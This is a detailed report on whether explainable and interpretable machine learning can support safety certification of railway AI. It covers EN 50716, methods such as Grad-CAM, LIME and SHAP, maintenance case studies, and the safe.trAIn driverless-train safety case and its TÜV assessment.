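People can read a model only while it is small. A tree with ten levels of questions can have 1,024 branches, and Rudin cites the psychological finding that people can handle about five to nine items at once. A random forest, which combines the outputs of many trees, is opaque in practice even though each tree is readable. An assessor also cannot tell from the tree whether 8 amperes is the right limit for a different type of motor, because that depends on the data.

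### What the rail software standard recommends

CENELEC's *Railway Applications* (2023), usually known as EN 50716, lists "Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning" in a table of software architecture techniques. The table marks it NR ("positively Not Recommended") at SIL 1 to 4 and gives no recommendation for or against it at Basic Integrity, the level below SIL 1. Several techniques that suit a small decision tree have much better marks.

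| Technique | Basic Integrity | SIL 1 and 2 | SIL 3 and 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI and machine learning | No recommendation | Not recommended | Not recommended |
| Decision tables, for specifying requirements | Recommended | Recommended | Highly recommended |
| Programs designed for easy analysis | Highly recommended | Highly recommended | Highly recommended |
| Tests at boundary values | No recommendation | Highly recommended | Highly recommended |
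| Tests that exercise every branch | No recommendation | Recommended | Highly recommended |

A developer may still use a technique that is "not recommended" after setting out the reasons in the software quality assurance plan or a document it refers to, but must then persuade the assessor. If the developer uses a combination of techniques that CENELEC has approved in advance, the assessor must accept the choice and can only check that the developer applied the techniques correctly.

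The entry covers machine learning as a whole, so it appears to include a decision tree that a program has learned from data. An annex gives four reasons for caution, and they fit networks much better than trees:

- The training data may be incomplete. This applies equally to the point-machine tree, whose records contained no welded contacts.
- Engineers cannot analyse the structure of the trained software, so they cannot tell how much of it their tests cover. This does not apply to a small tree.
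- It is hard to check whether the model has learned the right function. With a tree, an assessor can compare each branch with what engineers know about the equipment.
- Small changes to an input can change the output, because the model has learned correlations and not causes. Trees also learn correlations, but the values at which their outputs change are written in the branches.

Those who want only readable models in safety functions therefore have their own objection to the standard, which classifies a model by how developers made it rather than by whether anyone can read it.

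A draft amendment might ease this slightly. CENELEC's *Railway Applications* (2026) went out for comment in April 2026, with a deadline of 26 June. It adds no new technical requirements and mainly offers guidance on AI tools that help people develop software. BSI's *NWIP EN 50716:2023/prA1 Railway Applications*, a notice from the British standards body about the original proposal, attributes this restraint to the lack of mature, widely accepted standards for verifying AI in fields such as rail, which would have made less restrictive rules hard to justify. iTeh Standards' *Railway Applications*, a catalogue page for the draft, gives 25 April 2027 as the publication date.

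The draft would keep the NR marks but add a sentence limiting the table to "run-time functions", the software that operates in service. The table would not directly apply to support tools or to the production of source code. A developer could therefore argue that a program that proposes a tree is only a support tool, provided engineers check every branch, adopt the tree as their specification and develop the final code in the usual way. The program would still have to meet the standard's requirements for such tools. This argument would not work for a camera network, because the network itself runs on the train.

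The draft also drops the 2023 annex's statement that only industries without rigorous software verification were putting AI into products and industrial processes, but it keeps the four challenges.

Rail is stricter here than industry in general. IEC 61508-3, the general standard for safety software, is neutral on AI at SIL 1 and recommends against it only at higher levels, according to *Functional Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, a blog post by the chip maker Analog Devices.

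### Images of open track

The point-machine decision tree works because somebody has already reduced the movement of a switch to three meaningful measurements. By contrast, a single pixel in a camera image means almost nothing. A tree could test whether the 812th pixel in a certain row is brighter than 97, and anyone could understand that test, but the result would not indicate whether a person is on the track. Nobody has shown that a fully readable model can match a neural network at finding people in such images.

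Rudin's claim about accuracy is limited to structured data, and Rudin accepts that deep networks have brought major gains in computer vision. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019), which restates Rudin's position, rules out black boxes in high-stakes decisions "unless absolutely necessary" and doubts that they ever are. A black box may well be necessary for detecting people on open track.

Developers could make vision models partly readable, but not enough to allow the branch-by-branch check that a tree does. Rudin maintains that some forms of interpretability are possible in computer vision without a loss of accuracy, and suggests reasoning from past cases in complex domains. A detector of this kind might output "human" because part of an image resembles stored pictures of people. An assessor could look at those pictures and follow the final step, but a network would still have to measure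 the resemblance, and that measurement would be as opaque as before. Such a detector may still be useful to engineers looking for mistakes.

A more radical reply is to do without the function. Railways can fence the line, as driverless metros do, keep a driver in the cab, or limit the neural network to advising the driver. A railway that already has drivers may lose little by waiting. But open lines would not get fully driverless trains, and railways would still have any accidents that a good detector would have prevented by noticing something the driver missed. Railways therefore give up little by excluding opaque models from diagnosing switches or choosing a train's speed, where readable models are available, but they give up much more by excluding them from watching the track.

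### AI safety functions that assessors have accepted elsewhere

Other industries have begun to accept opaque models in safety functions. Invanta's *Safer industry thanks to AI* (2025) announced a certificate for a camera sensor that uses AI to detect people near an industrial machine and can stop the machine within milliseconds. According to the company, the sensor met SIL 1 under EN 61508, the European version of the general standard. SIL 1 is the least strict of the four integrity levels and the only one at which the standard does not recommend against AI.

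A more demanding example is a driverless terminal tractor, which moves trailers around ports and logistics yards. *Oxa autonomous tractor secures EU certification for AI safety* (Browning, 2026) reports that the German testing organisation TÜV SÜD certified the tractor under the EU's new Machinery Regulation. The British company Oxa developed the driving system, which uses AI to detect obstacles and avoid collisions. TÜV SÜD assessed both functions and the cybersecurity protections. It called the tractor the first machinery it had certified in which AI performs safety functions, while Oxa's chief executive, Paul Newman, called it "a world-first for Physical AI". If Invanta's announcement is accurate, an AI safety function in a stationary device had been certified more than a year earlier.

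The Machinery Regulation applies from 20 January 2027. Newman told Browning that manufacturers will then no longer be able to certify machine-learning safety functions themselves and will need an independent body to assess them. The rule covers what the regulation calls self-evolving behaviour, which does not obviously include a network with fixed weights. DTI's *Type examination of machines that use AI for safety functions* gives a Danish certification body's working definition, which includes models that finish training before use. A learned decision tree would presumably count under that definition too. The machinery rules and CENELEC's thus both treat machine learning as a special case, however readable the model is, but the machinery rules require an outside examination, while CENELEC recommends against the technique.

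The tractor's certification shows that an assessor can accept AI in a safety function, but it is much weaker evidence about trains. Neither Browning nor Business Quarter's *British autonomous technology secures EU certification* (2026) reports an integrity level, a failure rate or the evidence that persuaded TÜV SÜD about the perception software. A tractor in a yard can also stop much sooner than an express train, and a port operator can control who walks there. Business Quarter notes that operators are still responsible for assessing the risks at each site, and that the certificate covers one specified configuration of the vehicle.

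TÜV SÜD has also certified a competing tractor from Embotech. According to EVMagz, AI drives the vehicle while a separate "deterministic safety path" guards against its mistakes.

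## How explanation methods work and what they could show a certifier

Railways that want to monitor the track with a neural network could accept that the network is opaque and explain its outputs afterwards. These explanations may reveal when the network gives the right answer for the wrong reason, which testing can miss. If the test images come from the same places as the training images, a network can get a perfect score even if its reason is wrong on every image.

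Suppose engineers train a person detector on photographs of volunteers on the tracks at ten stations, and take most of their pictures of empty track on the open line. Nearly all the "human" images will show a platform edge, and few of the "no obstacle" images will. A platform edge is a long, straight line, which is much easier to detect than a person, so the network may learn to output "human" whenever an image contains a platform edge. If the engineers set aside a fifth of their images for testing, the test images will have the same pattern, so the network could score almost 100% and still miss a track worker between stations.

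Delseny and colleagues mention a well-known case of this kind, in which a program meant to tell wolves from huskies relied on the snow behind the wolves. Rail developers may be especially exposed to this problem. *RailGoerl24* (2025), a paper on images from a test centre in Görlitz, expects them to build person detection for GoA 3 and above from shared datasets. Any similar coincidence in a shared dataset would be in the data of every company that uses it.

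Engineers could find the fault without an explanation method by testing the network on people away from platforms and on platforms without people. The result would be stronger evidence than a heat map, but they would first have to suspect that the platform edge was the cause. Explanations are most useful for finding possible causes that nobody had thought of.

### Heat maps from gradients

A heat map colours the parts of an image that most influenced an output. The simplest kind uses backpropagation, the procedure that trains the network, to calculate how much the "human" score y would change if each pixel xₚ became slightly brighter:

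importance of pixel p = |∂y/∂xₚ|

These maps are often too speckled to read. Grad-CAM produces smoother ones from a late layer of a convolutional network, which is a network that slides small filters across the image. Each filter in the layer produces a coarse grid of numbers, called a feature map, with high values where the filter's pattern occurs. Grad-CAM calculates how strongly the score depends on each feature map Aᵏ by averaging the gradients over its Z cells:

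αₖ = (1/Z) Σᵢⱼ ∂y/∂Aᵏᵢⱼ

It then adds up the weighted maps, sets negative totals to zero, and stretches the result over the photograph:

heat at cell (i, j) = max(0, Σₖ αₖAᵏᵢⱼ)

In an invented example, one feature map responds to long edges and has a weight of 0.6, and another responds to heads and shoulders and has a weight of 0.1. A cell on the platform edge has values of 5 and 0 in the two maps, so its heat is 0.6 × 5 = 3. A cell on the person has values of 0 and 4, so its heat is 0.1 × 4 = 0.4. The heatmap is bright red along the platform and barely tinted over the person, so an engineer would notice the problem at a glance.

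Grad-CAM needs little computation, only one forward and one backward pass, but the user must have access to the network's internals. Its maps are also coarse. If the network reduces an image of 224 by 224 pixels to a 14-by-14 grid, each cell covers 16 by 16 pixels. A distant person may be smaller than one cell, and the map cannot separate them from the platform edge beside them. Even a sharp map shows only a location. Heat over a person in an orange jacket could mean that the network responded to the person's shape or to the colour orange.

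Another method, integrated gradients, starts from a baseline such as a black image and fades in the real one over perhaps 50 steps. The contribution of pixel p is

(xₚ − bₚ) × (average of ∂y/∂xₚ over the steps)

where bₚ is the pixel's baseline value. The contributions add up to the total change in the score, apart from small numerical errors, but the choice of baseline affects them. With a black baseline, a black coat receives no credit at all because its pixels never change. This would be a serious flaw in an investigation of why a detector misses people in dark clothing.

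Grad-CAM can be applied to time series, although *TRACE* (2026), which proposes a way to measure the explainability of AI systems in service, describes it as inapplicable to them. Grad-CAM needs only feature maps and gradients, and a network that slides filters along a recording of motor current has both. Its heatmap would mark moments in the recording. This matters for rail because, as Lefebvre Renard and colleagues note, many rail applications use tables and time series, while researchers concentrate on images.

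### LIME

LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations, needs only the network's inputs and outputs. An assessor could therefore apply it even if the manufacturer kept the weights secret. For an image, it works as follows:

1. Divide the image into patches, such as the person, the platform edge and the sky.
2. Make many copies with a random selection of patches greyed out.
3. Run the network on every copy and record the "human" score f(z). Here z is a list with a 1 for each visible patch and a 0 for each hidden one.
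4. Fit a simple linear model to the scores, giving more weight to copies that resemble the original.

The fourth step chooses the values w that minimise

Σ π(z) × (f(z) − w₀ − w₁z₁ − … − wₙzₙ)²

where the sum runs over all copies and π(z) shrinks exponentially as more of the image disappears. Each w estimates how much its patch adds to the score. For the station image, LIME might give the platform edge 0.5 and the person 0.1. With 1,000 copies and a network that takes 20 milliseconds per image, this would take 20 seconds if the copies ran one after another.

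Because LIME selects the hidden patches at random, a second run can give a different explanation. *TRACE* cites research in which the same prediction received "qualitatively different explanations" from one run to the next. Engineers can make LIME repeatable by fixing the random choices, but this doesn't show which of the possible explanations was right. Using more copies reduces the variation but takes more computation, and it doesn't make the altered images more realistic. A station with a grey rectangle in place of its platform edge looks like nothing in the training data, so the network's score for that copy may be a poor guide to how it handles real scenes.

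### Shapley values

In 1953 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed a way to divide a group's winnings fairly among its members. SHAP applies this method to models by treating the inputs as the members and the change in the score as the winnings.

Suppose a detector's "human" score depends on two inputs, the person (A) and the platform edge (B). The score is 0.1 with neither, 0.5 with A alone, 0.3 with B alone, and 0.9 with both. A adds 0.4 if it comes first and 0.6 if it comes after B, so Shapley's method averages over both orders.

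| Order | A adds | B adds |
|---|---|---|
| A first, then B | 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4 | 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4 |
| B first, then A | 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6 | 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 0.5 | 0.3 |

The two values sum to 0.8, which is the total change from 0.1 to 0.9. For n inputs, the value of input i is

φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

where the sum runs over every group S of the other inputs, v(S) is the score when only the inputs in S are present, and |S| is the number of inputs in S. The fraction is the share of all orders in which exactly the inputs in S come before i.

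The system could still be unsafe, although the result looks fairly reassuring because the person contributes more than the platform edge. Suppose the train brakes only when the score exceeds 0.6. A person on open track scores 0.5, so the train does not brake. An assessor cannot see this danger from the two averages alone, because Shapley's method splits the joint effect of A and B equally between them. An assessor who receives Shapley values should therefore also ask for the four scores behind them, which show the danger.

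Exact Shapley values soon take too long to compute as the number of inputs grows. An image divided into 20 patches has 2²⁰, or about a million, combinations of patches, and running the camera network on all of them at 20 milliseconds each would take nearly six hours. Kernel SHAP estimates the values from a sample of combinations. *A Reliability Study of Explainable AI for Freight Mode Classification* (2026), which explains models that predict how companies ship their goods, used 400 combinations per prediction. Each missing input also needs a substitute value, and the study drew these from 25 typical cases. Running all 400 combinations with each of the 25 cases takes 10,000 model runs, which is quick for a small freight model but would take more than three minutes for the camera network.

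The study also tested its Kernel SHAP code on a linear model, where a formula gives the exact values. The code's results matched those values to within 5 × 10⁻⁶. A rail developer could include such a check in the evidence for its explanation software. The check would catch programming errors, but it would not show that 400 combinations are enough for a deep network, which has no such formula.

Correlated inputs also cause problems for SHAP because it uses substitute values, a weakness that Lefebvre Renard and colleagues emphasise. If a slow switch movement always comes with a high motor current, replacing only the current creates a combination that never occurs. The Shapley values then depend partly on the model's output for such combinations.

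To turn these local explanations into a global one, engineers average the size of each input's Shapley value over many cases. A large average for platform edges across thousands of station images would be a clear warning, but it would only describe what the model relies on. *Predicting Delayed Train Trajectories on the Dutch Railway Network* (2026), which uses SHAP to study delay predictions, cautions that the values reflect correlation, not causation. A high value for snow in such a model doesn't prove that snow delays trains.

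### Counterfactuals

A counterfactual explanation describes a small change to the input that would have changed the output. For an image x, a program looks for the altered image x′ that minimises

d(x, x′), subject to f(x′) ≠ f(x)

where d measures the difference between the images. If d is pixel distance, this is essentially the search that produces adversarial examples, and the answer will probably be faint noise that explains nothing to a person. Engineers therefore have to restrict the search to meaningful changes, for example with a simulator that can move the person or remove the platform. The explanation might then be: "With the same person 30 metres further along, beyond the end of the platform, the output would have been 'no obstacle'."

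Seisenberger and colleagues suggest that counterfactuals could also help explain formal proofs to safety authorities. Anyone can check a counterfactual by running the network on the altered image, which is a great advantage. The method requires hundreds of runs for the search, a simulator, and evidence that the simulator's images are realistic. A counterfactual describes only one change, and the network may have other weaknesses nearby that the search did not find.

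Counterfactuals are much easier to find for models with a few meaningful inputs. If the point-machine tree blocks a switch after a movement of 6.4 seconds at 9 amperes, either shortening the movement to 6 seconds or lowering the current to 8 amperes would have made the switch usable. Which change counts as smaller depends on how the engineers weigh seconds against amperes.

### Concepts and prototypes

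Concept-based methods test whether a network relies on something that people have a word for. To test for platform edges, engineers collect perhaps 100 images with a platform edge and 100 without. They run all of them through the network, record the values in one of its layers, and fit a flat boundary between the two groups. The direction v that points straight across the boundary represents "more platform edge". For each image of a person, they then calculate

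S = ∇y(h) · v

where h stands for the layer's values and ∇y(h) is the gradient of the "human" score with respect to them. A positive S means that the score rises when the layer's values shift towards "platform edge". If S is positive for 92 of 100 people, platform edges probably push the score up in general. The engineers should repeat the calculation with randomly grouped images, because a meaningless direction can sometimes produce a high figure too.

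Calculating S takes little computing power, and most of the work is collecting images. The images need to be chosen carefully, because if people appear in most of the platform images but in few of the others, v will partly represent people. The method cannot reveal a concept that nobody thought to test.

Prototype methods build the explanation into the network. As in the case-based detector that Rudin's approach suggests, the network compares parts of the image with stored examples and calculates

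score = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₙsₙ

where each s is the similarity to one example and each w is its weight. A biased detector would display a stored picture of a platform edge next to its "human" output, and the engineers could delete that example and retrain. The sum is the model's real final step, so no second model has to imitate it. Developers have to choose this design before training, so they cannot use it to explain a finished network.

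### Published uses in rail

Rail engineers have used explanation methods mainly in maintenance. *Integrated Multiple-Defect Detection and Evaluation of Rail Wheel Tread Images* (Trilla, Bob-Manuel and colleagues, 2021) describes the most instructive example, a system for inspecting train wheels. Over two years, maintenance staff on London Underground's Northern line took 4,600 smartphone pictures of damaged wheel treads, the surfaces that roll on the rail. The researchers trained neural networks on 1,200 of these pictures to locate each defect, estimate its size and identify its type. Another small network, trained on 118 cases that engineers had assessed, turned the results into "go", "warning" or "stop".

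Trilla and colleagues then varied one input of this last network at a time to see how the "stop" score changed. A larger defect made "stop" less likely. The network had probably learned to treat size as a sign of a less urgent problem, because large defects in the data were often cracks from rolling contact fatigue, which do not by themselves take a train out of service. This is the platform-edge problem in a real rail system. An accuracy figure from similar wheels would not have revealed it, and the researchers found it with a much simpler technique than SHAP or Grad-CAM.

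The wheel system supports maintenance and is not a safety function. Separate written rules ensure that the system never ignores certain critical limits, and engineers review the pictures rated "stop". The researchers' preferred configuration would more than halve the engineers' workload but catch only 64% of the defects serious enough to stop a train. At the time, the engineers checked every picture and caught all of these defects.

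Other maintenance systems explain individual predictions. *An Explainable Machine Learning Framework for Railway Predictive Maintenance using Data Streams* (García-Méndez, de Arriba-Pérez and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that predicts faults in Porto metro trains from live sensor data. The software calculates the average, spread, quartiles and frequency content of each analogue signal over four time windows. A collection of decision trees then classifies the result, with accuracy above 99%, and the software describes the most relevant features in text and charts. The trees keep learning as new data arrives, which is acceptable in maintenance but contrary to EPSF's advice for safety functions. García-Méndez and colleagues also mention a 2019 study that used LIME to explain maintenance predictions for railway switches.

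Two studies by engineers at Alstom provide a confidence level instead of an explanation. In *CVCM Track Circuits Pre-emptive Failure Diagnostics for Predictive Maintenance*, Mukherjee, Di Santi and colleagues (2025) trained a network to recognise ten kinds of developing failure in track circuits, which detect trains through an electric current in the rails. The network classified about 99.3% of test signals correctly. The engineers added conformal prediction, which uses labelled examples kept out of training to decide how many possible diagnoses to report. At the 99% setting, the reported diagnoses should include the right one at least 99% of the time. The method reported 1.06 diagnoses on average at this setting.

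This guarantee concerns how often the set is right, and it holds only if new signals resemble the examples. It does not protect against a network that relies on a wrong reason, if that reason works equally well on the examples and the new signals. Mukherjee and colleagues had one laboratory recording for each kind of failure and cut each recording into thousands of short pulses. The network could therefore have learned some peculiarity of each recording, such as background noise, even though they processed the signals to remove noise. A heat map over time might show whether it did.

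Ci, Di Santi and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable, Technology-Agnostic Diagnosis and Predictive Maintenance for Point Machine using Deep Learning*, have better evidence on this point. They trained their network on a test bench and then applied it to 58,407 movements of 28 point machines in a working metro. It flagged 178 movements, and experts confirmed that all of them were anomalies. It also flagged 21 of 13,119 movements of a different type of machine, and experts confirmed those too. A network that had learned only the quirks of the test bench would probably have raised false alarms. But nobody labelled the movements that the network classed as normal, so the number of faults it missed in service is unknown.

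Diagnosing faults in track circuits is not safety-critical, although the circuits themselves are. According to *Track Component Failure Detection Using Data Analytics* (2025), any failure of a track circuit makes the section appear occupied, which stops trains. A wrong diagnosis therefore mainly causes delay.

The published use closest to a safety function is the recognition of trackside signals, which Lefebvre Renard and colleagues cite as an example of local explanation in industry. The developers started with more than 100,000 images from French trains and kept only 2,800, because many were near-duplicates. Removing these makes the test fairer, since a network can score well on near-duplicates of its training images by memorising them. The developers also reviewed the misread signals and found poor light, distance, curves and cluttered yards among the causes. Such a review covers only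 wrong answers, so it cannot find signals that the network read correctly for the wrong reason. The system would assist a driver, but it would become a safety function if a train obeyed its output without a driver to check it.

### Development, approval and operation

An explanation that is good enough for one purpose may be useless for another. During development, engineers can treat it as a hint. If a heat map suggests that the detector relies on platform edges, they can test it on photographs of people elsewhere. A wrong hint loses them only an afternoon, so LIME's variation between runs matters little here, and the wheel study shows that even a crude method can be useful.

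Evidence for approval has to meet a much higher standard, because the assessor needs to know that the explanation is correct. Delseny and colleagues wrote in 2021 that concrete methods for demonstrating correctness were still lacking. Tests of faithfulness are meant to provide such methods, but even a correct explanation supports only a narrow claim.

| Method | Claim it could support | What remains open |
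|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | In this image, the areas that raised the "human" score lay over the person. | Whether the network used the person's shape, clothing or something else in the same place. |
| LIME | Hiding the person lowers the score more than hiding any other patch. | Whether another run, or another way of hiding patches, would give the same ranking. |
| Shapley values | On average over all combinations, the person adds more than the surroundings. | Whether the person alone is enough to make the train brake. |
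| Counterfactual | The output is still "human" after the platform disappears from this scene. | What happens after changes that nobody tried. |
| Concept test | Platform edges do not generally raise the score. | Which untested concepts do. |
| Prototypes | The score is a weighted sum of similarities to these stored pictures. | Why the network considers two pictures similar. |

A safety case needs a claim about all scenes in the operational design domain. Suppose engineers examine 300 randomly chosen images and the explanations show the right reason in every one. If the images are representative and the explanations correct, the engineers can be 95% confident that wrong reasons occur in fewer than about 1% of scenes, because 0.99³⁰⁰ is about 0.05. This is useful, but it falls far short of a failure target of 10⁻⁷ or 10⁻⁹ per hour.

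Explanations could contribute more by showing why the developer chose certain tests. In the hazard record, the developer might note that the detector could rely on the surroundings to detect people, cite the heat maps that raised the suspicion, and link to a test on thousands of images of people away from platforms. The assessor would then judge the test results without having to trust the heat maps. The explanations would help by making the list of tests more complete, though nobody could prove that the list was finished.

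*Moving from automated trains to autonomous trains* (2023), an article by the European research project SAFEXPLAIN, separates evidence for certification from diagnosis while the train is running. In service, a program might compare each heat map with the detected person's position and raise an alarm if most of the heat lay elsewhere. Grad-CAM could probably keep up with a camera, but Kernel SHAP with 400 combinations and one substitute image would take 8 seconds, during which a train at 160 km/h covers about 356 metres. Faster computers would shorten the delay. If the train's safety depended on this alarm, the program that raised it would be part of the safety function and would also need verification.

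When a train is in service, heat maps help least with the most dangerous error, which is reporting "no obstacle" when a person is on the track. The program can still draw a map for the "human" score, but if the network did not respond to the person, the map will be blank where the person is, as it would be for an empty track. During development, engineers know from the label that a person is there and can investigate the blank area, but there is no label on a moving train.

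After an accident, investigators know what was on the track, so explanations become more useful. Delseny and colleagues point out that investigators must establish the scope of the failure as well as its cause. A heat map might suggest the cause, but investigators would have to test the network on many more images to decide whether the rest of the fleet can keep running.

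## Explanations in safety arguments for driverless trains

Developers can use a heat map to identify a useful test without including the map in a safety case. The German research project safe.trAIn tried to make explanations part of the evidence that an assessor reviews. From January 2022 to March 2025, sixteen organisations led by Siemens built a prototype that detects people and large obstacles ahead of a driverless regional train, and wrote a sample safety case for it. Two of the partners, the testing organisations TÜV Rheinland and TÜV NORD, assessed the safety case.

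The project did not express its safety target as failures per hour. Regional trains meet a dangerous obstacle less than once a year, according to Meller, Waschulzik and Weiß, in *Sichere KI am Beispiel fahrerloser Regionalzug*, the final report of Siemens Mobility. The partners therefore limited the share of encounters in which the system fails:

probability of failure on demand = 1 − (obstacles detected ÷ obstacles present) ≤ 1%

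A train that just met this target and encountered one obstacle a year would miss one about once a century. The partners derived the target from event trees, which trace the possible outcomes of a hazard, and equated it with SIL 2. A detector that nobody understood could meet the target, but someone would still have to prove it.

The partners based that proof on five pillars: a suitable development process, redundancy from different kinds of sensors and algorithms, an understanding of why the system behaves as it does, testing, and monitoring in service. Explanations belong to the third pillar, which was meant to show that the system does the right things for the right reasons. Meller and colleagues considered it unrealistic to explain the system from end to end, so they asked only for adequate explainability in each component.

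### The 22 safety concerns

The development process centred on a list of 22 "AI safety concerns", weaknesses specific to AI that could make a system unsafe. Schnitzer, Kilian and colleagues had proposed that developers show they have each concern under control. In *Assuring Safety of AI-based Systems* (2025), Zeller and Schnitzer, who both work at Siemens, describe how far the project got.

| How the project dealt with the concern | Concerns |
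|---|---|
| Measurements during training and verification | Over- and underfitting; lack of explainability; lack of robustness |
| Analysis of the data | Discriminative bias; inaccurate labels; insufficient representation; inappropriate splitting into training and test data |
| Reviews, documentation and established engineering practice | Inadequate definition of the operational design domain; inadequate planning of performance requirements; insufficient documentation; inappropriate transparency to stakeholders; untrustworthy data sources; missing understanding of the data; poor design choices; integration issues |
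| Tests on the real hardware or in the field | Hardware issues; operational data issues |
| Not shown to be under control | Problems with synthetic data; unreliability in corner cases; uncertainty; data drift |
| Judged irrelevant | Concept drift |

Concept drift is a change over time in what counts as the right answer. The project set it aside because people will not evolve during the lifetime of a train.

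The four open concerns, which are synthetic data, corner cases, uncertainty and data drift, are harder to dismiss. Developers need synthetic images because real accidents are rare, but Zeller and Schnitzer knew of no publication that adequately shows the gap between synthetic and real images to be harmless. For corner cases, the project would have needed a way to find rare situations within the operational design domain and a reliable detector for situations outside the training data. The project did not address how to demonstrate that the uncertainty concern had been resolved. Methods for detecting data drift exist, but the partners had not applied them to the train.

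The partners built a program called PROWL to detect unfamiliar objects. Weiß, Drabek and colleagues describe it in *safe.trAIn*, the final report of the research organisation Fraunhofer. PROWL stores typical features of each expected kind of object, taken from five to ten example images, and marks anything that resembles none of them as unknown. On images from a test site, it picked out a shopping trolley and a car on the track, but it also marked a small signal between the rails because nobody had listed such signals as expected objects. The researchers inserted unexpected objects, including a dinosaur, into some of the test pictures because they had no public rail images with real ones.

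Explainability, by contrast, was among the concerns that Zeller and Schnitzer considered manageable with existing methods. They cite a 2021 survey of interpretability methods by Linardatos and two co-authors as support. A survey can show that methods exist, but not that any of them made this detector understandable.

### Turning a concern into a requirement

No assessor can check a statement as vague as "the labels are accurate enough". Schnitzer and colleagues therefore split each concern into narrower goals, and derive requirements from these that are either true or false. They demonstrate this with the component that finds the track in a camera image. For inaccurate labels, their requirements include the following:

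- The people who label the images have passed a test on the labelling guideline. Without a guideline, one person might mark only the metal rails and another the whole track.
- A human inspector has reviewed more than x% of the labels.
- Errors in the labels make little difference to the result. To check this, engineers train one network on accurate labels and another on deliberately corrupted ones, and compare their performance P on the same test images: |P(accurate) − P(corrupted)| ≤ ε.

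A team of AI, safety and railway experts has to choose the values of x and ε for each application, because the method does not supply them. Schnitzer and colleagues warn that a fixed threshold for one component can create false confidence, because its effect on the whole train may be unclear. They also acknowledge that addressing all the concerns would not yield an estimate of how likely the system is to cause harm.

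Some requirements have to be met with an argument instead of a measurement. For example, experts have to approve a justification for leaving out adversarial examples, and the project's justification was that such an attack on a train is extremely unlikely.

The method paper does not work through "lack of explainability", but it does use a technique from explainable AI for a different concern, synthetic data. Engineers run real and synthetic images through the network and record how strongly the units in certain layers respond. The requirement is

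Δ(responses to real images, responses to synthetic images) ≤ ε

where Δ measures the distance between the two distributions. If the distance is small, the network probably processes both kinds of image in a similar way, so tests on synthetic images are a better guide to real track. This gives the technique a clear role in the safety argument, and the result is a number that nobody has to interpret by eye. However, synthetic data is one of the four concerns that the project could not show to be under control.

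The partners assigned every requirement to a stage of development. Developers would check labels while preparing the data, test robustness and explainability after training, and measure computing time on the train's hardware. Before the system controlled anything, it could run in "shadow mode" on trains in normal operation. Software could produce much of this evidence automatically, but experts still had to interpret some results, such as three-dimensional histograms of data quality.

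Fraunhofer and its partners put the results into diagrams that divide a main safety claim into smaller claims, with a piece of evidence at the end of each branch. They drew these diagrams for the track detector and for a component that combines camera and laser data. Explainability and transparency had a separate branch, alongside robustness, performance and data quality.

### What would count as explainable enough

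When the project began, its partners had very few metrics for explainability. Fraunhofer shortlisted four additional methods, including Grad-CAM and SHAP, and asked the partners in an anonymous survey which would help the safety argument most. One candidate would replace the network with a decision tree trained to imitate it, but Weiß and colleagues noted that such trees perform much worse.

The project eventually used 20 metrics, six of them under explainability and transparency. That category was broad enough to include ECS, which checks a dataset for imbalances and does not examine the network. Weiß and colleagues found no established procedure for deciding how many metrics are enough to demonstrate a property. The partners considered comparing the metrics with the evidence the safety case called for, but this would have required a complete safety case. They also considered deriving the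 number from standards, but these turned out to be too abstract.

One of the six metrics could have provided a pass mark. It turns a heat map into a score by keeping only the areas above a chosen level of importance and comparing them with the labelled position of the object:

score = (area in both the heat map and the label) ÷ (area in either)

A score of 1 means the important area and the labelled area coincide exactly, and 0 means they do not overlap. A detector that relies on platform edges would score low, because most of the important area would lie outside the person.

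The overlap score would be less useful for telling good reasons from bad ones within the labelled area. Suppose a person covers 80 cells of an image. A network that responds only to the person's orange jacket, which covers 40 cells, scores 40 ÷ 80 = 0.5. A network that responds to the head and legs, which cover 30 cells, scores 30 ÷ 80 = 0.375. With a pass mark of 0.45, engineers would accept the first network and reject the second, even though the head and legs are better evidence of a person than a jacket is. The score also depends on how important a cell of the heat map must be before the engineers count it. A higher cut-off shrinks the important area, which can lower the score of a network that uses the right features.

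Fraunhofer's "visual inspection coverage" takes a very different approach. Analysts use an interactive tool called ScrutinAI to search for weaknesses in the detector, for example by comparing its results for different groups of people. The metric is then

coverage = hours spent searching ÷ hours considered necessary

but it drops to 0 if the analysts find an unacceptable weakness. Weiß and colleagues present it mainly as an answer to the lack of explainability. In effect it measures how long competent people have looked without finding anything serious. That is a reasonable thing to record, but the result depends on who decides how many hours are necessary and which weaknesses are unacceptable. A tired analyst who overlooked a problem would also improve the score.

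The project's person detector scored 0. On RailSem19, a public set of railway images, an intermediate version found 849 of 4,995 people, or 17%. Many of the people it missed were far away or in crowded streets, so the figure cannot be compared directly with the 1% target, which concerns dangerous encounters. The analysts assumed that the detector could safely miss people under 30 pixels tall but should not miss anyone 36 pixels tall. The images from the project's own test site would have been more relevant, but they showed only two different people, and their labels were not ready in time.

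The search helped the developers even though the detector failed. The analysts found images in which the network detected one person but missed another beside them, and they traced some false alarms to railway equipment. Some apparent false alarms arose because the network's boxes around people differed from those in the labels. The analysts suggested excluding inner-city areas from the operational design domain because the detector was weak there.

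Another Fraunhofer method automated part of this search. An AI model labelled each person in the images with attributes such as age and clothing, and an algorithm then looked for combinations of attributes for which the detector did especially badly. In RailSem19, it identified the five groups of people on which the detector performed worst. Engineers can act on such results more easily than on a heat map, because the results describe in words whom the detector tends to miss. However, the labels were often wrong for subtle attributes such as posture and accessories, so some of the weaknesses the method finds may not be real.

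### The assessors' verdict

The TÜV assessors examined whether this evidence was convincing. In TÜV Rheinland's final report, *Partnerspezifischer Schlussbericht (gem. Nr 8.2 NKBF 98) Verbundprojekt safe.trAIn*, Röhrig (2025) concludes that the project had not fully demonstrated the effectiveness of its measures. The arguments for the choice of acceptance criteria and thresholds, the value of heat maps, and the scope of the tests were not yet persuasive. Heat maps were a concern because assessing them depends heavily on subjective interpretation. Röhrig acknowledges that limited resources and data may have caused these gaps.

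The report also finds that the individual AI components had weaknesses in explainability, and that it was unclear whether combining them improved performance. This is hard to reconcile with Zeller and Schnitzer's view that existing evaluations can deal with explainability. The two accounts are compatible only if "can deal with" means that suitable methods are available. On whether the methods worked for this train, TÜV Rheinland's judgement should count for more, because its task was to assess the sample safety case. It was also a project partner and led one of the work packages, so it had little reason to be harsher than an outsider.

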